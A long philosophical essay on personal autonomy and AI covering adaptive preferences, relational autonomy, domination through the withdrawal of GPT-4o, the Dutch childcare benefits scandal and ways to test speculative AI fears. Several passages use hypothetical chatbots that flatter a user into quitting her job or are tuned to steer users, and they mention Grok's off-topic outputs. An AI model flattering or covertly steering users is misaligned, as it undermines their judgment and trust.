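Donald Bruckner disagreed in 2009, arguing that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that they differ from the fox's in that the person endorses them. He has a point, because nearly everyone's wishes have adapted to something. A man who loves hiking might have loved sailing if he had grown up on the coast, but hiking is still his own passion.

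A recommender system is a good test of the idea. A fourteen-year-old girl might watch videos about both carpentry and make-up, but click on make-up slightly more often. After a few months, carpentry might disappear from her feed. If she misses it, can't find any and tells herself it was boring anyway, she is like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

But this is probably not the usual case. The fox could see the grapes, whereas the girl may not notice that anything is missing. Elster's mechanism doesn't apply to her, because she has no frustrated wish to get rid of. Her taste has narrowed through habit, which makes her more like Nussbaum's example, though her loss is far less serious.

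Some evidence suggests that recommendations affect what people say they like. In experiments that Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published in 2013, the ratings a system showed people significantly influenced the ratings they then gave to videos. This short-term effect on ratings doesn't establish that years of recommendations reshape a person's taste.

Suppose they do, and at twenty the girl is devoted to make-up and has forgotten about carpentry. She endorses her taste, so she passes Bruckner's test, but her endorsement counts for little if she has nothing to compare make-up with. It seems better to ask whether she could easily find out what she has missed and try it. If she spends a month in a workshop and then goes back to make-up, there is little left to object to. One could instead use Christman's fifth condition and say that the feed distorts her reflection because she can't see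 what it leaves out, but that would also apply to a small-town library, and it would leave few people with any tastes of their own.

### The contented servant

In some cases even a month in the workshop would change nothing. The best-known case is the philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is content and has no second thoughts. Frankfurt would have to say that her deference is her own, and Christman probably would too.

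Marilyn Friedman, who also treats reflection as central to autonomy, accepts a similar conclusion. In her view, even a woman who stays with an abusive husband can be autonomous, if she stays because of religious or moral norms she really cares about. Autonomy is one value among others, and she may rank it below her marriage. Friedman adds that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

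Many philosophers find this hard to accept and add substantive conditions to the definition of autonomy. On strong substantive accounts, certain preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. Hill thinks the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal, so no amount of reflection would make her servility autonomous.

Weaker accounts allow a person to have any preferences but require her to have a certain attitude to herself. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental disorder. She trusts him and medicine, and comes to doubt that she is fit to run her own life. She can reason as well as before, but Benson argues that she has lost autonomy along with her sense of her own worth. Carolyn McLeod requires justified self-trust, which rules out trusting oneself too much as well as too little. The chatbot left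 the flattered woman with too high an opinion of herself, so she, like the doctor's wife, can no longer judge what she is capable of.

Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances rather than her state of mind. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a person is autonomous when she has "de facto power and authority" over matters of fundamental importance to her life, within a framework of values she has set for herself. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". Oshana also considers a newly freed prisoner who would rather be back in his cell. He is autonomous despite that wish, as long as he is capable of running his life.

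For Oshana, then, whether the woman was autonomous depends only a little on her conversation with the chatbot. It depends mostly on whether she had real control over her working life, which involves her options and her freedom from other people's power. According to Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Stoljar's 2014 account has a related requirement, that autonomous people must be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. On this view, if the woman resigned because her family believes that mothers belong at home, and would have shunned her for staying, she was not autonomous, even if she reflected carefully and shares their belief.

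Philosophers usually call such accounts "relational" because they define autonomy partly by a person's relations with others. The word can also refer more loosely to any account that recognises how much people's abilities depend on their upbringing and relationships, a dependence Christman would accept.

Catriona Mackenzie has tried to reconcile these accounts by treating autonomy as a concept with three dimensions. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, which is what Oshana describes. Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to do so, which is what accounts based on reflection describe. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to answer for the decision. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* lists seven conditions under these three headings and notes that,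 in Mackenzie's theory, assessments of autonomy depend on context. Self-determination roughly matches what earlier sections called agency, and self-governance roughly matches what they called competence and authenticity.

Self-authorisation is a further condition, which the woman who asks the chatbot about everything may fail to meet even if she has plenty of options and a good mind. If her sister asks why she quit and she can say only that the chatbot recommended it, she no longer treats the decision as hers to defend. Andrea Westlund makes readiness to answer to others the core of autonomy. For Westlund, a woman with very traditional views can still be autonomous, as long as she is prepared to respond to people who question them.

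Mackenzie's scheme is useful for sorting problems, but it leaves open how the three dimensions combine. Stoljar asks, for example, whether someone who has only one of them could be fully autonomous.

### Respect for people who choose differently

Critics charge that substantive and relational accounts are disrespectful. If a rational woman has considered her traditional marriage and values it, a philosopher who says she is not autonomous contradicts her judgment about her own life. A chatbot that treated every wish to stay at home with small children as a symptom of oppression would insult many of the women who used it.

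Khader also warns that if living under oppression is enough to make a person non-autonomous, then in practice the people with the least power lose one of the main protections that autonomy provides in political theory, which is protection from others who would overrule them for their own good. Khader discusses women who veil themselves partly because they depend on the income from a shrine, and that income depends on their visible purity. A reformer who closed the shrine to liberate them would leave them poorer, and the women understand their situation better than the reformer does.

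The defenders reply that saying a person lacks autonomy is not the same as disrespecting her. Stoljar has argued this herself, and the reply works well for Oshana's account, on which the fault lies in a woman's circumstances and not in her mind. The natural remedy is to give her more control, and overruling her would leave her with even less. Oshana accepts that her account is "perfectionist" in a sense, meaning that it favours some ways of living over others, but she holds that other considerations can outweigh our commitment to autonomy.

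The reply is less convincing for Hill's account, which does find a fault in the wife's values. It also doesn't fully answer Khader, since officials who want to overrule people may not care why a philosopher called those people non-autonomous. It is safest to treat whether someone is autonomous and what others may do about it as separate questions, because the answer to the first doesn't by itself settle the second.

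### Where the accounts split

The table applies four of the accounts to the woman's resignation. For Christman, the entries concern the conviction behind it.

| Version | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman | Oshana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reflects and agrees | Her own | Her own | Her own, unless she would reject it on learning its history | Depends on her control over her working life |
| The chatbot flattered her | Her own, if she wants this wish to move her | Not her own, if the flattery subverted her reflection | Depends on how she would react to learning of the flattery | As above |
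| Its maker tuned it to favour quitting | Her own, if she wants this wish to move her | Not her own, if the tuning subverted her reflection | Depends on how she would react to learning of the payments | As above |
| She asks it everything | Depends on whether she wants to rely on it | Her own, if she can still reflect critically | Not her own, if she can no longer reflect critically or would reject the habit | As above, and on whether she could stop |

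The philosophers come closest to agreeing about the woman who reflects, though Oshana would still ask about her circumstances. They differ most about flattery and tuning, because Frankfurt ignores where a wish came from, while all the others except Oshana take it into account.

None of the four treats tuning as clearly worse than flattery. Yet many people would be far angrier to learn that a company had taken money to steer them than that a chatbot had flattered them out of habit. Christman's survey article *Constructing the Inner Citadel* helps explain this by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy". It can mean a person's actual ability to govern herself, or her right that others not try to undermine that ability. The company violates this right even if its attempt fails because she reflects carefully and would have resigned anyway. We can therefore fault the company without proof that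 it changed her mind, though we would need evidence about her to claim that she lost autonomy.

### Feeling autonomous

Most empirical research on autonomy measures the sense of ownership that self-determination theory stresses. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed the theory, count autonomy among people's basic needs, along with competence and close relationships. A person is autonomous in their sense when she feels that she acts willingly, without pressure, and that her actions express what she values. (Mackenzie uses "self-determination" to mean something different.) In a typical questionnaire, people rate how far they agree that their decisions reflect what they really want. Those with higher scores tend to report greater wellbeing, so the feeling is worth studying in its own right.

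People can feel in charge of choices that are not their own, as a shopper steered by an advertiser may. The flattered woman would probably score very high on a measure of this feeling in the week she resigned, since flattery works by making her feel sure of herself. The woman with the tuned chatbot would notice nothing unusual, and the Deferential Wife might well report that her decisions reflect exactly what she wants.

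A person can also score low on a choice that is her own. Suppose the woman who reflected carefully reads an article a month later about people who let chatbots run their lives, and begins to wonder whether she really decided for herself. Her score drops, although nothing about how she made the decision has changed. Or suppose a man stays in a job he hates to pay for his brother's medical treatment. He has thought about it and would choose the same again, but he feels trapped every morning. Deci and Ryan do count an unpleasant duty as autonomous if the person has made its purpose their own, so a careful questionnaire might classify his choice correctly, but he might still answer it inaccurately on a bad morning.

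Prunkl suggests asking people whether they endorse their decisions on reflection, which gets closer to the philosophical notion. But this works only if they know why they acted. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, cites psychological research suggesting that people cannot observe their mental processes through introspection. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, acknowledges that accounts like his seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

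Christman's conditions suggest a better experiment. Researchers could ask users whether they stand by a decision, then tell them how the chatbot's developers trained it and who paid for its advice, and ask again. If a user changes her answer, that is much better evidence about whether the choice was her own than any rating of how free she felt. This experiment would still miss the Deferential Wife, who would give the same answer both times. Researchers also couldn't learn from it whether the woman who resigned had anywhere else to go.

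## Freedom, options and dependence on another's power

Freedom is different from autonomy, and whether the woman who resigned had anywhere else to go is a question about her freedom. A political prisoner can live by values she has examined for decades and still be unable to leave her cell. A flattered chatbot user can have a dozen job offers and choose among them because of a conviction she would reject if she knew where it came from. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) distinguishes the freedom to act, which depends on what other people leave open to a person, from acting freely, which depends on how and why she acts. The freedom to act mostly concerns agency. Philosophers disagree about what takes this freedom away, and their answers lead to different complaints about AI.

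### Open doors and worthwhile options

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative from positive liberty. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people don't obstruct what she could otherwise do, and positive liberty to the extent that she is her own master. Only human beings can reduce negative liberty, though they may do so indirectly and without meaning to. Being unable to jump ten feet into the air therefore doesn't make someone unfree, and a poor man is unfree to buy bread only if human arrangements keep him poor. Blocking an option reduces a person's negative liberty even if she doesn't want that option, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell.

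If every employer in town buys the same screening software and it rejects the woman because of a gap in her CV, Berlin could call her unfree, even though nobody set out to exclude her. He couldn't call her unfree if employers turned her down because she can't do the work.

Berlin worried that rulers might use the idea of self-mastery to divide a person into a foolish everyday self and a rational "real" self, and then force her to do what the real self supposedly wants. He accepted that coercing people for their own good sometimes benefits them, but he denied that they have therefore chosen it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that restricts a user for her safety may defend the restriction as protection, but shouldn't describe it as her choice.

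Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires more than an absence of interference. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz explains "adequate" with two examples. In the first, a man falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food, but he can decide only whether to eat now or later, or when to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so she can never think about anything except staying alive. No other person has interfered with either of them, but neither has much say in how their life goes, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all desperate.

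The number of options therefore matters less than what they are. A streaming service with ten thousand series does little for the autonomy of a man whom screening software has rejected for every job, loan and flat. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* adds that some options, like the song of the sirens, entice people away from plans they care about, so a person may have more control over her life without them. Wall also describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen but never chooses for herself. An AI agent could put its user in this position by booking exactly the holidays she likes, and she might enjoy every one of them but still lack control over her life.

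### Power that nobody uses

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit argues that people are not free if someone else can take away their options. He imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people go through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. The idea goes back to the Roman republicans, who held that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. Pettit applies it to husbands in societies that give them power over their wives, and to employers, including companies, that can fire workers at will.

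Pettit holds that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that he can interfere with it at his own discretion, "with little or no difficulty or danger". Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Interference that the person affected controls doesn't count as domination. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023) retells Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Similarly, an app doesn't dominate a user by locking her out after an hour if she set that limit herself.

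*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. The argument from domination runs as follows:

1. People come to depend on an AI system for things that matter to them.
2. Its owner can change it, withdraw it or steer its answers at will.
3. No effective check binds the owner.
4. People who depend on something that another can alter at will and unchecked are unfree, whether or not the other ever alters it.

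It follows that users are unfree even if the owner behaves well. What happened to one of OpenAI's models is a good test of this argument, because OpenAI used its power and many users objected.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it carried out the removal.

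OpenAI explained that it had made the newer models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because most people used ChatGPT for free and could no longer choose GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

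There is little doubt that an owner can change or withdraw a model at will. It is less clear whether withdrawing a product counts as interference. A baker who closes her shop takes away her customers' favourite bread, but nobody would say that she had dominated them. Yet an employer who fires a worker also just stops providing something, and Pettit counts the power to do so as domination. The difference seems to be that the worker can't easily do without the job. The argument that a model's owner dominates its users therefore depends on how hard it would be for them to do without the model.

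More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), but using a system doesn't necessarily mean depending on it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, published over nine days in August 2025 under a hashtag protesting the removal of GPT-4o. About 13% of the posts described relying on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called the model a business partner and said its removal without notice was a huge blow. The posts show that some people depended on GPT-4o, but not how many, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to join the protest.

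Many of the protesters described their loss in terms Pettit would recognise. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and called this a basic right. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Pettit would probably not call this a basic right. He thinks a free person needs protection in her basic liberties, such as speech, movement and changing jobs, and picking a favourite chatbot is hardly one of these. But a blind man who uses a model to read his letters has a stronger claim, because he needs it to exercise basic liberties.

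OpenAI's change of mind in August suggests that users could restrain it. Losing subscribers costs money, so the company could not act entirely as it pleased. But OpenAI still decided whether to listen, and some of the August posts read like appeals to a kindly master. "I forgive you if you keep 4o forever," one user promised. When OpenAI retired the model in February, the number of #keep4o posts reached its highest level in Wu's data, and the company did not give in.

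The law offers users limited protection. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content, consumers can end a contract free of charge if a change makes the service noticeably worse for them, but the company doesn't have to keep the old version running. Steering is even harder to check, because outsiders may never notice it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

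### Probable interference and the freedom to switch

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the last premise of the argument, that unchecked power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. Carter holds that other people make someone unfree to do something only if they make it impossible for that person. A three-metre wall that a man can't climb makes him unfree to enter his neighbour's garden, but a two-metre wall that he could climb with huge effort only makes it harder. By this standard, users became unfree to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 February. They were still free to reach an older version through OpenAI's interface for programmers, if they could manage the technical work.

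Carter and Kramer hold that a power nobody has used can reduce a person's overall freedom, even though it makes no action impossible. Overall freedom depends on the combinations of actions open to her and on how likely others are to block them. Moen explains this with Kramer's example of Ernest, whom a bully allows to eat an apple only after Ernest has flattered him. Ernest can't eat the apple without flattering the bully, so he has fewer combinations of actions to choose from.

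Pettit objects that, if only probable interference matters, a slave could make himself freer by ingratiating himself with his master. Kramer replies with the example of Ernest, whose flattery itself takes away some of his freedom. But Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on this view, interference with a slave is a matter of likelihood. For many readers, this misses what is wrong with slavery.

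The critics object that if freedom required that nobody could ever interfere, no one would be free, since anybody might break the law and get away with it. Pettit asks only for safeguards strong enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This standard is reasonable but vague, and it's hard to say what it would require of a company with hundreds of millions of users.

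The dispute makes little difference in the case of GPT-4o. OpenAI retires models regularly, so anyone who built her working day around one was likely to lose it, and Carter could count that as a loss of overall freedom even before the announcement. The two accounts lead to different conclusions when an owner has a power it is very unlikely to use. Suppose an AI company could cut off every newspaper that criticised it, but had never shown any sign of wanting to. Pettit would say the newspapers were already unfree, while Carter would say they had lost very little freedom, though he could still favour a law against cutting them off, as a precaution.

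A more practical reply to the argument is that users can switch. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to draft emails can move to a rival, and a company has little power over customers who can leave easily. The protesters seldom discussed this. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and only 2.3% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the writer complained that nothing else was equivalent. Some users clearly saw no replacement, whether because they had fitted their work around how the model behaved or because they were attached to it. These figures don't prove that users were unable to switch, because those who had found a good replacement probably stopped posting.

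A user who switches also moves to another owner with the same powers. Competition should make owners more careful, as it does with employers, but companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A user can escape an owner's power to withdraw a model only by running a copy on a machine she controls, and OpenAI never released GPT-4o in a form that allowed this.

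The argument from domination is therefore weak for most users. It is sound for some, especially those who need a particular system for something important and would find it hard to replace.

### Decisions about people

A person can at least decline to use a chatbot. She usually has no say in what software a government uses to assess her.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which became a political crisis between 2018 and 2021, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed their benefits over minor errors. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they accused of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Some parents lost their homes or jobs. In December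 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

These parents lost the options that would have let them work and have somebody look after their children. Nobody manipulated them, and they knew throughout that this was the life they wanted. Some spent years dealing with letters, appeals and debts, and came to resemble Raz's hunted woman, who has no time for anything but survival.

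AI played a part in this, but not the largest one. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described a model that the tax authority had used since 2013 to score applications for risk. The model learned from past cases, and the applications with the highest scores went to an official, who wasn't told why they had scored high. The model used Dutch citizenship as a factor, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, criticises risk scores in criminal courts because defendants are judged by what other people with similar profiles have done. A parent whose application is checked because of her citizenship is judged in the same way.

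However, the model only selected applications for checking. The ruinous debts came from the authority's strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Many families also came under suspicion because investigators targeted whole childminding agencies, which they could have done without any algorithm. Under milder rules, the same biased model would have unfairly burdened foreigners with extra paperwork, but it would not have ruined them. Removing the bias while keeping the rules would only have changed which families the authority ruined.

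### What Article 22 guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

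The word "solely" limits this protection considerably. A Dutch official handled the applications that the model had flagged, so the tax authority could have argued that the article didn't apply. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. It is doubtful whether the ruling covers a score that merely leads to a check.

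The Dutch parents also dealt with people for years, and that didn't protect them. A right to human intervention helps if the person who intervenes has the time, information and authority to reach a different result. It does not protect anyone from a harsh rule, or from a company that changes its chatbot for everyone at once.

### Harms done and powers held

A parliamentary inquiry and several courts have established what happened to the Dutch parents. OpenAI confirmed in its own announcements that it withdrew GPT-4o, but most of the evidence of how this harmed users comes from their own posts.

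There is less evidence of owners steering what their chatbots say. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed at once because the replies were out of place. A slight, lasting bias in the advice that millions of people receive would be much harder to detect and could do far more harm. Owners have the power to introduce such a bias, but neither the Grok incident nor the withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that any of them has done so. On Pettit's view, users are already less free because owners have this power, while on Carter's we would first need to know how likely owners are to use it.

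## How to tell a well-grounded fear from a speculative one

Some people consider it an urgent danger that AI companies could secretly bias their chatbots' advice, while others want to see a case first. Philosophers had much the same disagreement in the 2000s about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

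In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a pattern he found in debates about life extension, brain implants and similar technologies, in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present". A writer might start by conjecturing that implants could one day read people's thoughts, then ask how the law should protect the privacy of people with implants. By the end of the page, she has dropped the "if" and treats the implants as something lawmakers have to deal with.

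With AI, it is easy to draw conclusions from a hypothetical without giving any reason to believe it will happen. For example, someone might argue that if chatbots could talk anyone into anything, elections would no longer express what voters want, so we must redesign elections now. The conditional may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a reason to believe that chatbots will ever be that persuasive.

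Nordmann accepts some kinds of thinking about the future. He contrasts these debates with the one about global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He also accepts forecasts that researchers already use to justify funded projects. By that standard, it is legitimate to worry about AI agents that take over people's decisions at work, because companies are openly spending money to build them.

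One of Nordmann's examples has aged badly. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that we should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of taking an incredible future seriously merely because nobody could rule it out. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Nordmann could fairly reply that he was criticising an argument, and that the passage he quoted offered no evidence for the date. But the example still suggests that we shouldn't dismiss a forecast because it sounds incredible.

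Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists have to look ahead, since a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance. She also argued that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them is still best. Her example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would destroy the Earth.

Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), answers that physicists could dismiss this fear because particles from space hit the planet all the time with the same or higher energies. He calls reasoning like Roache's a "mere possibility argument" and points out that anyone can construct one against almost anything. A vaccine could possibly cause autism, but it's just as possible that it protects against it. Researchers made progress by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children,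 who had equal rates of autism, and by looking for a mechanism, which nobody found.

Hansson allows that a mere possibility is sometimes reason enough to avoid an action. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is a good argument for putting it down. He loses nothing by doing so, and he has no comparable reason to pull the trigger. Most decisions about AI are harder. A chatbot might undermine a shy teenager's confidence, but it might also help him find the courage to speak in class, so keeping it from him could do harm too.

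Roache seems right that ethicists must look ahead, and Nordmann seems right that they must not forget that the futures they discuss are hypothetical. Armin Grunwald takes a position between the two. He argues that speculation has a place in thinking about technology as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it doesn't count as applied ethics.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar recommends limiting attention to systems that are plausible extensions of today's, used in a society much like the present one, and asking which of their features make harm more likely. An agent that could misread an angry message and send the woman's resignation letter is well within that limit. Lazar thinks such work is most useful when a technology is improving fast, could spread soon after its discovery, could turn out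 very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. He considers the speed of AI's spread the most contentious of these conditions, because many organisations adopt new tools slowly, while a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people with a software update.

### Whether distant fears crowd out present harms

Speculation takes up time that ethicists could spend on other problems. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complained that their colleagues discussed thought-reading implants while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, and it could alter a patient's moods and even personality.

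Critics of distant fears about AI make a similar charge. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They found many bold claims with little support, and argue that such speculation makes it harder to regulate present harms. But their review doesn't cover preprints, where much of the technical research on AI safety first appears.

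*AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, argues that people who hand their judgments to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to make them, and that fantasies of a cataclysm obscure this subtler harm. This may be true, but the essay does not measure the loss, so its claim is also conjecture. It also dismissed the idea that AI could plan and pursue a goal through several steps, which AI agents now do routinely.

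*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about catastrophes makes people care less about present problems. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about problems like bias and misinformation. In one experiment, people who read these items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

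A few headlines can't show whether talk of extinction diverts research budgets or parliamentary time from AI's immediate problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that claim largely unsupported too, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But that attention might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question, which seems right.

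Distant and present fears about autonomy also overlap. An official who approves whatever the software proposes is a problem today, and millions of such officials would be a step towards the gradual disempowerment that some researchers fear. Studying how such officials work would help to assess both fears.

### Six tests

The reasons for believing in a danger matter more than how far away it is. Six questions can help test those reasons. No single author proposed them as a set; they combine ideas from the theory of autonomy, standard risk assessment and the work of the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill.

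| Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which part of autonomy do people lose? | Theory of autonomy |
| By what mechanism? | Bradford Hill |
| How large is the effect against a realistic baseline? | Bradford Hill and risk assessment |
| How many people does it reach? | Risk assessment |
| Does it last, and can anyone undo it? | Risk assessment |
| Would those affected endorse the influence if they understood it? | Theory of autonomy |

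In a 1965 lecture, Bradford Hill asked when doctors may conclude that something in people's surroundings causes a disease rather than merely occurring alongside it. He suggested nine things to consider: how strong the association is, how consistent it is across studies, how specific it is, whether the cause comes first, whether more exposure brings more disease, whether a mechanism is plausible, whether the idea fits what else is known, whether experiments support it, and whether similar causes have similar effects. He called them viewpoints and warned against treating them as strict rules.

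Risk assessors traditionally multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied.

A fear is impossible to check unless it is clear what people would lose. "AI will control us" could mean that people will believe what a company wants them to believe, forget how to make decisions, or have no choice about the software used to judge them. Each would require different evidence.

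A mechanism is a chain of steps, and it helps to check whether anyone has observed each one. For the flattering chatbot, the steps might be that users give higher ratings to agreeable replies, that training on these ratings makes the model more agreeable, and that agreeable replies change what users decide. Evidence for the first two steps does not establish the third. Bradford Hill also warned that what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day, so the lack of a known mechanism is a reason to doubt a fear but doesn't refute it.

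The baseline for judging harm is what people would do without the AI system. The woman with the job might otherwise have asked her sister, read a magazine or lain awake worrying, and none of these would have led her to a perfectly balanced view. A researcher who compares the chatbot with an ideal counsellor will exaggerate the harm. The researcher also needs to know which came first. If students who use chatbots heavily write worse essays, the chatbots may have weakened their writing, or weak writers may use chatbots more because they need more help.

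An assessment has to consider both how strongly a system affects each person and how many people it affects. An influence that changes one decision in a thousand is hard to notice in any one person's life, but if a billion users each make one decision, it changes a million of them. A system may also ruin a few hundred people while hardly changing the average.

Whether a loss lasts depends partly on who could reverse it. A man who relies too much on a chatbot can practise deciding for himself again, but someone who has lost the right to appeal against an automated decision needs a court or a parliament to restore it.

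The question about endorsement, which follows Christman's account, keeps ordinary help from counting as a loss of autonomy. For example, most drivers would still want to use their navigation app if they understood how it works. This test can give the wrong result, as the case of the Deferential Wife shows.

Adding up the answers as if they were points would be a mistake, because a fear with good answers to five of the questions may still be speculative if nobody has found any effect.

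### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments often can't wait until researchers have answered all six questions. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term and warns that it may be too late to act once the evidence exists. Bengio chairs one of these two bodies and co-chairs the other, so their views are not independent. The problem is still real, because by the time a five-year study of schoolchildren is finished, hardly anyone will be using the chatbots it examined.

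Weak evidence of harm does not show that the risk is low. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Before then, shuttles had flown 24 times without such a disaster. But even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so the clean record was of very little use in judging which estimate was correct.

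Small studies of AI have the same weakness. Suppose researchers follow 300 chatbot users for a year and none of them loses the ability to make decisions alone. When something happens in none of *n* cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate at 3/*n*. Here that is 1 in 100, or ten million people among a billion users. The study is too small to rule out harm on that scale, though it doesn't show that such harm is occurring. A large, careful study that finds no harm is stronger evidence against a fear, and the research on vaccines and autism includes several.

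A precautionary rule guides decisions while the evidence is still uncertain. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The rule doesn't justify every measure against every conceivable danger.

Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Arithmetic supports this. If a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth taking on average whenever the harm's probability exceeds *C*/*H*. For a harm a hundred times as large as the cost, the threshold is 1%. If the precaution works only half the time, it doubles to 2%.

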